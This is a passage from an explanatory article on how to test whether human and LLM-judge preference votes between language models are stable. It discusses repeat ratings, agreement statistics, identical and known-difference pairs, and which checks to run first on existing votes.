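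More than 80% of the variance is therefore interaction or error, and the study can't separate the two without repeats. The researchers argue that it reflects real differences in taste, because for six of the seven readers, overall preferences matched their votes on at least one specific quality, such as engagement, much more often than expected by chance. But readers answered all the questions about a pair together, so someone who chose a favourite on a whim could have favoured it on the other questions too, and then chosen differently a week later.

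The researchers also mention three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. This is weak evidence that readers can recognise a clear difference in quality, because coin flips would produce about one unanimous pair in 60.

The win rates were very uncertain because there were only seven readers. In one comparison, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o, with a 95% interval from 43% to 78%. The interval would have been about half as wide if the votes had been independent.

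*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* comes closer to the full design. Several raters scored each pair of answers. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and some pairs contained two identical answers. On a five-point scale of overall similarity, all 24 repeat ratings were within one point of the same rater's original rating, while ratings by two different people were within one point of each other 78% of the time. This suggests that raters had stable but different standards, although 24 repeats are few. The ratings measured similarity, so they don't show whether preferences would be as stable.

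Large preference datasets usually have several raters but no planned repeats. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately for helpfulness. Agreement was modest in both. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as a real conflict if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

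Repeated verdicts from LLM judges cost very little. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) had two open models judge 40 items with 48 versions of the instructions, in both orders and four times each, for a total of 15,360 verdicts per judge at each randomness setting. According to the paper, variance shares don't show whether a judge is right. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how often repeated verdicts split evenly and whether they lean towards the correct answer.

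### Explanations that still look alike

Under forced choice, random clicking and true indifference look the same, even when raters repeat their votes. A tie button helps if people use it. A more reliable check is to include pairs in which one answer is clearly worse, for instance because it responds to a different prompt. Raters who read the answers will choose the better one even if they are indifferent on the other pairs, while random clickers will choose it half the time and have only a 3% chance of getting five such pairs right. Screening can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 original judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

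Raters who call everything a tie would pass the identical-pair test, so the test also needs pairs with a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests LLM judges in this way. Some of its pairs have the same content and differ only in citation-like presentation, so the correct verdict is a tie. In others, both final answers are correct but one has better reasoning, so a judge that calls them a tie has missed a real difference.

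Scoring each answer on its own can also distinguish equal quality from equal failure, which a head-to-head preference rate cannot do. The scores don't have to be precise, so this can work even if an LLM judge gives many answers the same score. People's scores can be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Averaging over raters and repeating some of the scores would reduce the problem.

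It may be enough to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three sources of variation in ratings: different interpretations of the task, lapses of attention, and having to choose one option when several seem reasonable. A rater who can mark both answers as acceptable doesn't have to choose arbitrarily. However, the method assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, which the known-difference pairs would help to check.

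### Where to start with existing votes

Someone who already has votes can run several checks on them before paying for more. The easiest is to count the ties and, if possible, compare their share with a baseline from the same raters.

Arena occasionally paired a model with itself when it briefly served the same model from two sources at once. These battles were useless for ranking, but their share of ties would have provided a baseline for how often voters name a winner between equal models. Arena says they were very rare and has filtered them out since October 2025. Battles between different versions of one model are a rough substitute.

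The next check is to sort the votes by category, which requires only a topic label for each prompt. Suppose 1,000 decisive votes divide equally between code and prose. If A's true win rates are 55% on code and 45% on prose, the difference has about an 88% chance of being statistically significant. If the rates are 52% and 48%, the chance is only about one in four. When the votes include rater identities, grouping them by rater takes equally little work and shows whether some people consistently favour one model.

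The third-opponent test comes next because it requires other models that both A and B have faced often enough. It can show that A and B aren't interchangeable, but not whether prompts or raters cause the difference.

If the explanation is still unclear, the buyer needs new data. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can show whether ratings are valid. Asking raters to repeat 100 of their comparisons measures their self-agreement to within about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 68%. Another 100 votes from new raters on the same pairs would show whether other people agree. Giving each rater five identical pairs and five pairs with a known better answer would catch most random clickers. Scoring the answers separately can wait until last because 100 prompts mean 200 answers to score. It is most useful when many votes are ties.
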